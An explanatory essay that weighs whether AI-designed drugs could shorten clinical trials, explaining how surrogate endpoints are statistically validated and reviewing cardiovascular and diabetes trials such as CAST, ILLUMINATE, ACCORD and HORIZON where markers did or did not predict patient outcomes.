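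Amodei's one-year figure is most believable for diseases that kill or disable many patients within months, such as advanced pancreatic cancer. A trial of a drug that halved the death rate from such a disease would need few patients and little follow-up, and doctors would accept more uncertainty about the drug's long-term harms. For chronic diseases, two or three years in trials seems a more realistic minimum under present rules, even for an excellent drug. That would still be a great improvement on ten and a half years, but it would allow only a few successive attempts in a decade.

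### Would stronger drugs rescue osteoporosis research?

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which thins the bones and mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, because rats lose bone in a similar way after their ovaries are removed, and drugs that help the rats tend to help people. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet she counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development, when many companies should be working on the disease if predicting success were the main problem.

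She blames the cost of counting fractures. Even people at high risk break bones only occasionally, and falls, age and other illnesses affect who does. A phase 3 trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Cheap generic drugs probably put investors off too, since a new drug would have to be clearly better to sell at a high price.

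The osteoporosis trials are good evidence for Teslo's claim that a drug's likely success doesn't make its trial fast. They are weaker evidence against Amodei, because the drugs' effects were mostly modest. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* compares fractures outside the spine in 15 trials. Among participants without diabetes, 18 to 60 per 1,000 on placebo had such a fracture each year, and no drug reduced the rate by more than 29%. The best drugs are much better at preventing spine fractures, but patients and doctors also want fewer broken hips and wrists.

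If people on placebo have 30 fractures per 1,000 people a year, a three-year trial would need about 7,800 people to detect a 20% reduction and fewer than 1,000 to detect a 50% reduction. This comparison overstates the stronger drug's advantage, because doctors would hesitate to give high-risk patients a placebo for three years when effective drugs exist. If the control group instead took a drug that already prevents a quarter of fractures, a new drug that prevented half would have a hazard ratio of 0.67 against the old one, and the trial would need about 3,400 people for three years. At the cost per patient that Teslo's figures imply, that trial might cost between $170 million and $210 million.

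Much stronger drugs could therefore make osteoporosis worth investing in again. They would do less to shorten each trial, because a company that wanted to finish in one year would have to recruit about 10,000 people. A smaller trial would also be less likely to detect harms.

A very effective drug may need a larger trial to check its safety than to prove its benefit. In its main trial, LOFT, the osteoporosis drug odanacatib cut fractures outside the spine by 27% among people without diabetes. Merck abandoned it because it raised the risk of strokes and other cardiovascular events, according to a review of bone drugs, *The impact of medication on osseointegration and implant anchorage in bone*. If a drug raised the risk of stroke by 30%, from 1% a year to 1.3%, the trial of 3,400 people would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the increase. An 80% chance would take about 13,000 people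 for three years, close to the size of the trials that investors now avoid.

The reader who disagreed with Teslo about AI also made the best case for a shorter trial. If a few months on a new drug left every patient healthy in every way doctors could measure, they wrote, nobody would need 15 years of studies. That is convincing for psoriasis, where patients can see the result. But most people with osteoporosis feel well until a bone breaks, so doctors would have to rely on bone scans. Researchers would then need to know how well a better scan predicts fewer fractures, and getting that link through the FDA's formal process took 12 years.

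## Testing whether a marker can stand in for a patient's outcome

People with thin bones have more fractures, so a bone scan helps doctors predict who will have one. But a company that wants to use the scan in place of counting fractures needs to know whether fractures fall by a predictable amount when a drug thickens bone. The new bone might be dense but brittle. Scans would then improve while people kept breaking their hips, even though people with thin bones still had more fractures than others.

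Since the late 1980s, statisticians have been developing ways to test whether a marker can stand in for a patient's outcome. The method they now rely on most compares results across many completed trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. No such trials exist for a new marker of a neglected disease.

### Why a good predictor can mislead

"A correlate does not a surrogate make," the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote in 1996. They drew four diagrams of how a surrogate can fail, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces in adapted form:

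- The marker is off the causal path. In pneumonia, the infection causes both the fever and the danger to life. A pill that only lowers the patient's temperature leaves the bacteria alone.
- The disease has other paths. Blood pressure is one cause of heart attacks, but cholesterol and smoking also contribute. A drug that acts only on blood pressure leaves the other causes in place, so it may help less than expected.
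- The drug works by a path that misses the marker. The number of cigarettes people smoke could stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of anti-smoking classes. It would reveal nothing about a pill that protected smokers' lungs, and a useful drug would look like a failure.
- The drug has effects unrelated to the disease. The osteoporosis drug odanacatib raised the risk of stroke, which no bone scan could have shown.

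Hormone therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed that the therapy protected the heart. But in a randomised trial, women given estrogen plus progestin had more heart attacks and other cardiac events than women given a placebo. The marker improved while patients got worse, even though cholesterol does contribute to heart disease. The hormones probably did harm by another route, perhaps by making blood clot more easily.

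A drug can do harm even without a second route to the outcome, because the average change in the marker doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose a marker protects everyone in an invented group of 100 patients. In 90 of them, a drug raises the marker by 10 points, and each point adds a tenth of a month of life. In the other 10, it lowers the marker by 20 points, and each point lost shortens life by a month. The average reading rises by 7 points, yet the group loses a net 110 months of life. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), it can happen even when the marker and the outcome are perfectly correlated.

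Doctors can also weaken the link by acting on the marker. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give the example of breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. If the removed tissue still contains cancer, the patient may get more aggressive treatment afterwards. A drug that clears fewer tumours could then match a better one on survival, because more of its patients received the extra treatment.

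### Tests that use a single trial

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, offered the first formal definition. A marker qualifies only if a test of whether the drug changes the marker is also a valid test of whether the drug changes the outcome. Researchers usually check this through four conditions, known as the Prentice criteria:

1. The drug changes the marker.
2. The drug changes the outcome.
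3. The marker predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same marker reading, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they got.

In symbols, the fourth condition is f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where T is the outcome, S the marker and Z the treatment. In a stroke trial, people with a blood pressure of 130 would need the same stroke rate whether they took the drug or the placebo. The drug's whole effect on strokes would have to pass through blood pressure, which statisticians call full mediation.

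Few drugs act that cleanly, so the Institute for Progress describes the criteria as too rigid. The second condition is also awkward, because once a trial has shown that a drug changes the outcome, the company no longer needs a surrogate for that drug. The fourth is hard to test fairly. A trial randomly assigns people to the drug or placebo, but not to a blood pressure reading, so people who reach 130 on the drug may differ in other ways from those who reach it on placebo.

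A company also needs to know that a drug which changes the marker will change the outcome. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that the fourth condition, on its own, guarantees only the reverse, that a drug which changes the outcome will change the marker.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding markers that would meet his definition. He cited a large heart disease trial in which participants lowered their blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but coronary deaths did not fall as expected. He thought such changes might take a long time to have their full effect and might never make up for years of earlier damage.

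Since full mediation is so rare, a natural next step was to ask how much of the drug's effect passes through the marker. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, proposed the proportion explained:

PE = 1 − b₂ / b₁

Here b₁ is the drug's effect on the outcome, and b₂ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the marker. If b₂ is 0, the marker explains 100% of the effect.

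A trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine followed 3,806 middle-aged men for an average of 7.4 years. About 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug. An analysis of the trial estimated how much of the drug's effect cholesterol explained. On the scale it used, the effect was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol and −0.131 afterwards, so cholesterol explained about half of it. But the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

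The interval is so wide because the formula divides one uncertain number by another. The drug's effect was only about twice its standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could have shifted it), and Freedman and colleagues concluded that it must be at least four times its standard error to give a useful answer. For a drug of the same strength, that would take a trial of about 13,000 men. Even then, if cholesterol truly explained all of the drug's effect, researchers would have a 92% chance of showing that it explained at least half, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters.

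Even in a bigger trial, the result would depend on the scale, and 50% on one reasonable scale can be 73% on another. The result can also exceed 100%, which is hard to interpret. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) applied the formula to two ovarian cancer trials and got 134%, because the remaining effect had changed direction after the adjustment.

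### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed combining many trials instead, and measuring two associations separately.

The patient-level association is the link between marker and outcome among individual patients, after adjusting for their trial and treatment. If it is strong, a doctor can use the marker to judge a patient's outlook.

The trial-level association is the relationship between drugs' effects on the marker and their effects on the outcome. Researchers plot each trial as a dot, with the drug's effect on the marker on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other, and fit a line through the dots. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the marker effects account for, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Each dot represents a fair comparison because treatments were assigned at random within the trial. A company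 that wants to replace the outcome with the marker needs this association to be strong.

A marker can predict which patients will do better without predicting how much a treatment will improve their outcomes. In 12 trials of drug treatment before breast cancer surgery, patients whose tumours disappeared later relapsed, progressed or died at less than half the rate of those whose tumours remained. But across the trials, treatments' effects on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse, progression or death (trial-level R² = 0.03).

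In their 2000 paper, Buyse and colleagues demonstrated the method by testing whether the time until the cancer grew could stand in for survival in four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. Four points were too few to fit a line, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 points. The R² was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the patient level, and they concluded that the surrogate was good enough to use.

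That conclusion needs some caution. Some hospitals had only a handful of patients. If a hospital's treated patients happened to have slow-growing tumours, both the time to growth and survival would look better there, whatever the drugs did. Part of the 0.94 therefore probably reflects the patient-level association. All four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the result is weak evidence about other treatments. Using the surrogate would also have saved only a modest amount of time, since most patients died within a year of their cancer growing.

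Their other example was a trial in macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. They tested whether the change in a patient's vision after six months could stand in for the change after a year. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the patient-level R² was 0.48, which they judged too low, even though the surrogate was an earlier measurement of the same outcome.

### The smallest change that predicts a benefit

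Researchers can't tell from a trial-level R² of 0.7 or 0.9 whether a particular drug will help. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical figure, the smallest effect on the marker needed to predict any benefit to patients.

An invented example shows how to calculate it. Suppose that past trials in one disease produced this line:

predicted ln(HR) = 0.05 − 0.10x

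Here x is the percentage by which a drug improves the marker compared with the control group, and HR is the hazard ratio for death. The dots don't fall exactly on the line, so each prediction has a 95% margin of ±0.157. To be confident of a benefit, researchers need even the unfavourable end of that margin to be below zero, which corresponds to a hazard ratio below 1:

0.05 − 0.10x + 0.157 < 0, so x > 2.07

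The surrogate threshold effect is therefore about 2.1%. The table shows the predictions for drugs of different strengths.

| Improvement in the marker | Predicted hazard ratio | 95% prediction range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.23 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.81 to 1.11 |
| 2.1% | 0.85 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.75 |

A drug that improves the marker by 1% would probably reduce deaths slightly, but it could also increase them by 11%. A 3% improvement is enough to predict a benefit if the trial measured it precisely. If the true improvement could be anywhere from 1.8% to 4.2%, a cautious regulator would want a larger trial, because 1.8% is too small to predict a benefit. A regulator who wanted to be confident that deaths would fall by at least 10% would need an improvement of about 3.1%.

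The threshold also depends on how much evidence the line is based on. With fewer or smaller trials, the margin might be ±0.35, which would raise the threshold to 4%.

A much stronger drug, of the kind Amodei expects from AI, would easily clear any of these thresholds. Suppose the earlier drugs improved the marker by 1% to 6%, and a new one improves it by 20%. The line gives a hazard ratio of 0.14, or 86% fewer deaths. That prediction assumes the benefit keeps growing at the same rate far beyond the range researchers have observed, but it might level off or even reverse. Blood pressure and blood sugar, for example, are dangerous when they fall too low. For an exceptionally strong drug, the marker could support a prediction that the drug helps, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

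### How many trials it takes

As *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) explains, researchers can validate a surrogate only if earlier studies measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. The single-trial tests need one completed trial, preferably a very large one with a clear effect, while the trial-level method needs many trials.

The number of trials matters more than the number of patients, because each trial supplies only one data point. By a standard approximation for correlations, an R² of 0.8 from ten trials is compatible with a true value from about 0.37 to 0.95. Raising the lower end of that range to 0.6 would take about 26 trials, though ten would be enough if the estimated R² were 0.9.

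The FDA has never published a cut-off for how strong the association between a surrogate and an outcome must be. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi et al., 2026) examines the rules one research group set for itself when asking the agency to accept a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate was minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells that sensitive tests can still find after treatment. To call it validated, the group required a strong patient-level association and a trial-level R² above 0.8 by at least one of two methods, with neither estimate below 0.7 and a lower confidence limit above 0.6. For "reasonably likely" status, a strong patient-level association alone was enough.

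Ge and colleagues then simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials with a known true association and counted how often the surrogate would have passed.

| True trial-level R² | Passed as validated | Passed as reasonably likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3–6% | 99–100% |
| 0.65 | 23–26% | 97–100% |
| 0.95 | 49–75% | 97–100% |

The rule for validated surrogates rejected at least a quarter of the excellent surrogates and accepted about a quarter of the mediocre ones. The weaker rule accepted almost all surrogates, mainly because the method greatly overestimated the patient-level association. When the marker and the outcome had no patient-level link, the true odds ratio was 1, but the average estimate was 5.6, and the rule required only a value above 3. The FDA also weighs other evidence, so these are not error rates for its decisions. They show that a poor surrogate can satisfy a reasonable-looking statistical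 rule.

Ge and colleagues also analysed 11 real myeloma trials, using progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) as the outcome. The trial-level R² was about 0.7, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.89. Progression-free survival is itself often a surrogate for overall survival.

The trials also need to have different results. If every drug has roughly the same effect, the dots sit in a clump and many lines fit them equally well, which was partly the case in myeloma. The problem is worse for a disease with no effective drugs. Its failed trials can discredit a marker that improved when patients didn't, but they can't show that improving a marker helps patients. Researchers would have to use clinical endpoints to show that the first few effective drugs work, and only then could they validate a surrogate for later drugs.

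Many surrogates in current use lack this kind of support. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients across trials. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

### Drugs that work in a new way

A surrogate passes these tests only for particular treatments in particular patients. Prentice included this limit in his definition. He thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but was unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Freedman and colleagues likewise thought their cholesterol result was encouraging for drugs that work similarly to cholestyramine. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* states that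 acceptance depends partly on the disease, the patients, how the drug works and what other treatments exist.

A surrogate's reliability can change as other treatments become available. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98 when patients had few further options. A later analysis, cited by Buyse and colleagues in 2022, put it at 0.46. They suggest that the association may weaken as patients gain more effective treatments to take after their cancer progresses. A surrogate may therefore need rechecking as medicine improves, and more often if progress speeds up.

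A marker is hardest to rely on when a drug works in a new way. Buyse and colleagues wrote in 2000 that assuming a marker's relationship to outcomes under earlier treatments will hold for a new one involves a "leap of faith", based mainly on biology. The new drug may affect the disease through different pathways from earlier drugs, or cause new harms.

How well earlier evidence for a surrogate applies to an AI-designed drug depends on what AI contributed. Zasocitinib is a new molecule for a familiar target, so if psoriasis trials had needed a surrogate, evidence from the older pill would have been fairly relevant. Earlier evidence would be less relevant for rentosertib, because AI chose its target as well. The discoveries that Amodei's forecast relies on will often lead to drugs with mechanisms that no earlier trial has tested, so existing surrogates would help least with the most original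 drugs.

A surrogate is more likely to hold for a new class of drug if it has already worked for several others. If five classes of drug lower blood pressure, each in a different way, and strokes fall by the expected amount each time, a sixth class that lowers blood pressure will probably reduce strokes as expected too. Researchers can check this by fitting the relationship between the effects on blood pressure and on strokes to all the classes but one, then seeing how well it predicts the effect on strokes in the class they left out. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) describes a more formal approach, which allows the relationship to differ between classes. The estimate for a class with few trials can draw partly on data from the other classes, but for a class with no trials it depends entirely on those data.

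AI might also make it more reliable to infer a patient's outcome from a marker. A system that understood the body much better than today's scientists do could predict more of a drug's side effects and rule out more of the ways a marker might mislead, which would be very valuable. But regulators would have good reason to ask how often such predictions had been right for earlier drugs with new mechanisms, and answering that would require trials that followed patients to the outcome.

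In the invented example, if a regulator doubled the prediction margin to ±0.314 for a drug with a new mechanism, the threshold would rise from 2.1% to 3.6%. A 3% improvement in the marker would then be enough for a drug in a familiar class but not for the first drug in a new one. The doubling is a guess, and nobody can replace it with a measured figure until some drugs in the new class have completed trials that count deaths. A company could still use the marker to choose a dose or drop a weak candidate early. If the first drugs in the class improved both the marker and survival, later ones might need only the short trial.

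## Checking markers against outcomes: heart disease and diabetes

Heart disease and diabetes have the longest record of markers that researchers later checked against what happened to patients. Heart attacks and strokes are common enough for trials to count, and many trials have counted them since the 1960s. Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol predicted patients' outcomes in trial after trial. Other markers looked almost as convincing beforehand but failed, and in some cases patients died as a result.

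### Irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat at the wrong moment can start a fatal rhythm, so suppressing the extra beats made sense. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well, and many doctors prescribed these drugs to survivors who had no symptoms.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US government funded, began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats disappeared or nearly did. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison was known to respond to the drugs on this marker. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients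 on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In a heart with scarred or blood-starved areas, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the kind of rhythm doctors were trying to prevent. Doctors couldn't detect that danger by counting extra beats, and they were unlikely to notice it in their own patients because some heart attack survivors die suddenly whatever they take.

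### HDL cholesterol

HDL particles carry cholesterol away from artery walls, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. In long-running population studies, each extra milligram per decilitre was associated with a 2% to 3% lower risk. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles.

In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 high-risk patients took a statin, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, when 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on the statin alone. Heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent in the torcetrapib group. The drug also raised blood pressure by about 5 points and increased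 aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, so at least part of the harm was probably unrelated to cholesterol.

That left open whether raising HDL with fewer side effects would help. Niacin, a B vitamin that raises HDL at high doses, had been in use for decades. AIM-HIGH tested it in 3,414 patients and HPS2-THRIVE in 25,673, again added to a statin. HDL rose by a modest 6 or 7 milligrams per decilitre, and the hazard ratios for cardiovascular events were 1.02 and 0.96, neither clearly different from 1. Patients on niacin in HPS2-THRIVE also had more diabetes, bleeding and infections. In a trial of 12,092 patients, evacetrapib, a later CETP blocker without most of torcetrapib's side effects, more than doubled HDL, but the hazard ratio was 1.01.

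After four trials and three drugs, the most likely explanation is that a person's HDL level does not itself affect the risk of heart disease. People with obesity, diabetes or high blood fats tend to have low HDL, and those conditions damage the arteries.

### Blood sugar

Doctors track diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over about three months. They had some reason to trust it, because in a 1993 trial in type 1 diabetes, tight control of blood sugar reduced new eye damage by 76%. People with higher HbA1c also have more heart attacks, so researchers hoped that lowering blood sugar would protect the heart too.

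ACCORD tested this in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Half aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, the other half for 7% to 7.9%. A year later the typical readings were 6.4% and 7.5%. The researchers ended the intensive treatment early, after an average of three and a half years, because 257 people in that group had died compared with 203 in the other. But the intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks.

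Nobody has established why more of them died. They had more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, gained more weight and took more drugs in combination. ADVANCE, a similar trial with 11,140 participants that lowered blood sugar more gradually, found no increase in deaths. So lowering the same marker can have different results, depending on how doctors lower it.

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone was approved in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The estimate was based on only 158 heart attacks, and the true increase could have been anywhere from 3% to 98%. The manufacturer's trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients for five and a half years. Patients on rosiglitazone had twice as much heart failure but no overall increase in cardiovascular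 deaths and hospital stays. Critics pointed out that patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after an independent team rechecked RECORD's data. Fourteen years after approval, experts still disagreed about whether rosiglitazone caused heart attacks, because none of the early trials had been large or long enough to tell.

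The dispute led the FDA in 2008 to begin asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out serious harm to the heart. One of the resulting trials, EMPA-REG OUTCOME, gave empagliflozin or a placebo to 7,020 patients with heart disease. HbA1c fell by about half a percentage point more on the drug than on placebo, and the rate of cardiovascular death was 38% lower. The benefit appeared within months, too soon for lower blood sugar to explain it, and probably comes from the drug's effects on the kidneys and heart. A trial that measured only HbA1c would have missed it.

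### Blood pressure and LDL, the successes

The first serious test of blood pressure as a marker was a 1967 trial of 143 American men with very high readings. In under two years, there were 27 severe complications on placebo and 2 on treatment. In 2016, Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants. For every 10-point fall in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), strokes fell by 27% and deaths by 13%. Diuretics, beta blockers and several other classes of drug lower blood pressure in different ways, and the benefit mostly matches the size of the fall. In the ALLHAT trial, however, twice as many patients developed heart failure on doxazosin as on an old diuretic, even though doxazosin lowered blood pressure almost as well.

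The case for LDL began with people whose genes give them very high LDL from birth, many of whom have heart attacks in their thirties or forties. In 1984 a trial of cholestyramine showed a modest benefit from lowering LDL in middle-aged men. The FDA approved the first statin three years later because it lowered LDL, although no trial had yet shown that statins save lives. A trial of simvastatin in 4,444 Scandinavian heart patients showed this in 1994. The drug lowered LDL by 35%, and after five years 182 patients taking it had died, compared with 256 on placebo.

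By 2010 researchers could combine 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Major vascular events fell by about a fifth for each 1 mmol/L (39 milligrams per decilitre) reduction in LDL. *Lipoprotein(a) in the statin era* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. But all of those trials tested statins, which also reduce inflammation, so some scientists suspected that the benefit came from something other than lower LDL.

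Trials of other drug classes largely settled the matter. Ezetimibe blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, and in 2015 a trial of 18,144 patients showed a small benefit, about as large as its small effect on LDL would predict. Antibodies against PCSK9, a protein that limits the liver's ability to clear LDL, reduced cardiovascular events in a 2017 trial of 27,564 patients, though they don't lower the usual blood marker of inflammation. Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2016 Brian Ference and colleagues compared people with variants in the gene that statins target and people with variants in the PCSK9 gene. For the same reduction in LDL, both groups had almost the same reduction in cardiovascular risk.

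Gathering the evidence for LDL as a marker took 33 years, from 1984 to 2017, and about 30 large outcome trials. Companies can now get LDL-lowering drugs approved sooner because of it. The FDA approved bempedoic acid, another new class of drug, in 2020 because it lowered LDL, three years before a trial of 13,970 patients showed that it reduced cardiovascular events by 13%.

Even lowering LDL doesn't always help patients. Torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter, but deaths rose, and evacetrapib lowered it by almost a third without any benefit. One proposed reason is that evacetrapib reduced the cholesterol in LDL particles more than it reduced their number, and the number may matter more. LDL is therefore a dependable surrogate for drugs that help the liver clear these particles, but less so for drugs that affect them in unusual ways.

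### Lipoprotein(a), the latest test

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), resembles an LDL particle with an extra protein attached. About one person in five has a level high enough to raise the risk of heart disease. Diet and statins don't lower it, because a single gene largely determines each person's level.

That makes Lp(a) well suited to Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inheritance as a natural experiment. Chance decides which version of a gene a child gets from each parent, much as it decides who gets the drug in a randomised trial. If people born with a version that raises a marker also have more disease, that is evidence that the marker is a cause rather than a side effect of something else. *Lipoprotein(a) as a Causal Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease* reports that, among 40,486 Danes, each doubling of inherited Lp(a) was associated with a 22% higher risk of a heart attack.

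Novartis tested the idea with pelacarsen, a monthly injection that stops the liver making the extra protein. The HORIZON trial enrolled 8,350 patients with high Lp(a) who had already had a heart attack, a stroke or blocked leg arteries. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) gives the results, which Nissen presented on 7 November. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on pelacarsen had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.1% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.02 overall and 1.00 among patients with the highest Lp(a) levels. Novartis has dropped the drug. Nissen told CNN that a good result had been "uniformly expected", according to CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026).

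Typical Lp(a) levels in the two HORIZON groups differed by roughly 80 milligrams per decilitre. Hong and colleagues report two genetic estimates of how far Lp(a) must fall to match a 1 mmol/L fall in LDL, 65.7 and 101.5 milligrams per decilitre. *Considerations for routinely testing for high lipoprotein(a)* gives an estimate from a Danish population study that a level 50 milligrams per decilitre lower for five years would mean about 20% fewer events. To show how far off the predictions were, the table scales each estimate to HORIZON, assuming that lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L prevents a fifth of events.

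| Basis | Expected change in events |
|---|---|
| Genetic estimate, 101.5 mg/dL | 16% fewer |
| Genetic estimate, 65.7 mg/dL | 24% fewer |
| Danish population study | 30% fewer |
| HORIZON's actual result | 2% more (range: 10% fewer to 15% more) |

With 1,014 events, the trial had a good chance of detecting even the smallest of these predicted benefits. In the pelacarsen group, 35% of patients stopped the injections, compared with 18% on placebo, which would have diluted a real effect. But even if that 35% had got no benefit at any point, the lowest prediction would still have been about 11% fewer events, just outside the range consistent with the result.

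Genes change a marker for life, while a trial changes it for a few years in late middle age, so the predictions have to assume how much smaller the effect in a trial will be. Scientists know the ratio for LDL. *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* reports that a lifelong reduction of 1 mmol/L lowers the risk of coronary disease by 54.5%, about two and a half times the effect in five-year statin trials. The estimates for Lp(a) assume the same ratio. If Lp(a) does most of its damage while plaques are first forming, five years of treatment at the age of 60 may achieve almost nothing. *Using genetic association data to guide drug discovery and development* gives a general warning about the difference between lifelong and short-term changes, though it uses Lp(a) to show how genetics can help design a trial.

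HORIZON's investigators also suggest that their patients, whose median LDL was only 65 milligrams per decilitre, were already too well treated for a further benefit to show. *Five Trials, Five Different Questions* (Moreira, Peres Filho and colleagues, 2026) lists other possibilities, including that pelacarsen didn't lower Lp(a) enough and that only one component of the particle does harm. It was written before Novartis released the full data. The 78% reduction in Lp(a) makes the first possibility less likely, though some newer drugs lower it by more than 90%.

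Four more trials, with about 46,000 participants in total, are testing those newer drugs. Only one excludes everyone who has already had a heart attack or stroke, so it is the best test of whether HORIZON started treatment too late. It should finish in October 2031. For now, Lp(a) remains a useful predictor of risk, but not a surrogate for what a drug will do. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' advice that everyone should have their Lp(a) measured.

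### Inflammation

On the same day, researchers reported a second failure. Inflamed arteries are more likely to cause heart attacks, and in 2017 the CANTOS trial showed that reducing inflammation could help. Canakinumab, which blocks a signalling protein called interleukin-1β, reduced cardiovascular events by 15% at one of the doses tested. Interleukin-6 (IL-6) acts later in the same pathway. NephJC's *ZEUS* (2026) describes a follow-up analysis in which CANTOS patients benefited in proportion to the change in their IL-6. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the trial randomly assigned patients to canakinumab but could not randomly assign how their IL-6 responded.

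Genetic studies also suggested that IL-6 contributes to coronary disease. One common variant weakens IL-6 signaling by changing the receptor that IL-6 binds to. *The interleukin-6 receptor as a target for prevention of coronary heart disease* (2012) linked this variant to lower levels of C-reactive protein (CRP), the usual blood marker of inflammation, in up to 133,449 people. Each copy of the variant lowers coronary risk by 3.4%, according to *Anti-Inflammatory Therapy for Atherosclerosis*.

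In the ZEUS trial, 6,376 people with diseased arteries, kidney disease and raised CRP received monthly injections of either ziltivekimab, an antibody that blocks IL-6, or a placebo. *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026) reports that after two years, IL-6 had fallen by 76 percentage points more with the drug than with the placebo, and CRP by 64 points more. Over a median of 33 months, 17.6% of the ziltivekimab group and 17.7% of the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. Serious infections were more common with the drug, at 20.4% against 17.9%.

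The drug and the gene variant may not be equivalent. People with the variant shed more of the receptor into their blood, and their IL-6 levels rise, whereas ziltivekimab removes IL-6 and doesn't target the receptor. IL-6 can also signal in two ways, and *Interleukin-6 "Trans-Signaling" and Ischemic Vascular Disease* had noted that the variant couldn't show which mattered for the heart. The patients in the ziltivekimab trial were also about ten years older than those in CANTOS and had more kidney disease, diabetes and heart failure. Paul Ridker, who led both trials, thinks blocking IL-6 may still work in other patients. ARTEMIS, a trial in people treated for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, is testing that.

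### Can genetic evidence replace outcome trials?

Genetic evidence has a mixed record in these cases. It was right about LDL, and it identified PCSK9 as a promising target years before any trial tested a drug against it. It was also right about HDL, but it came too late, after Pfizer had abandoned torcetrapib and AIM-HIGH had ended. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL without changing other blood fats. If HDL were protective, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as non-carriers. For Lp(a) and IL-6, genetic evidence suggested benefits that the first large trials did not find.

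Four markers are too few to give a success rate, but we have reason to trust the negative findings more. If a lifetime of higher HDL does nothing for the heart, a few years of it are unlikely to help. But even if a lifetime of lower Lp(a) protects the heart, a few years of it might not. Genetics is therefore more useful to companies for deciding which outcome trials to skip than for replacing the ones worth running.

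In a 2024 *Nature* paper, however, Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated that drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as drugs without it. Only about one in ten drugs succeeds overall, so most genetically supported drugs still fail.

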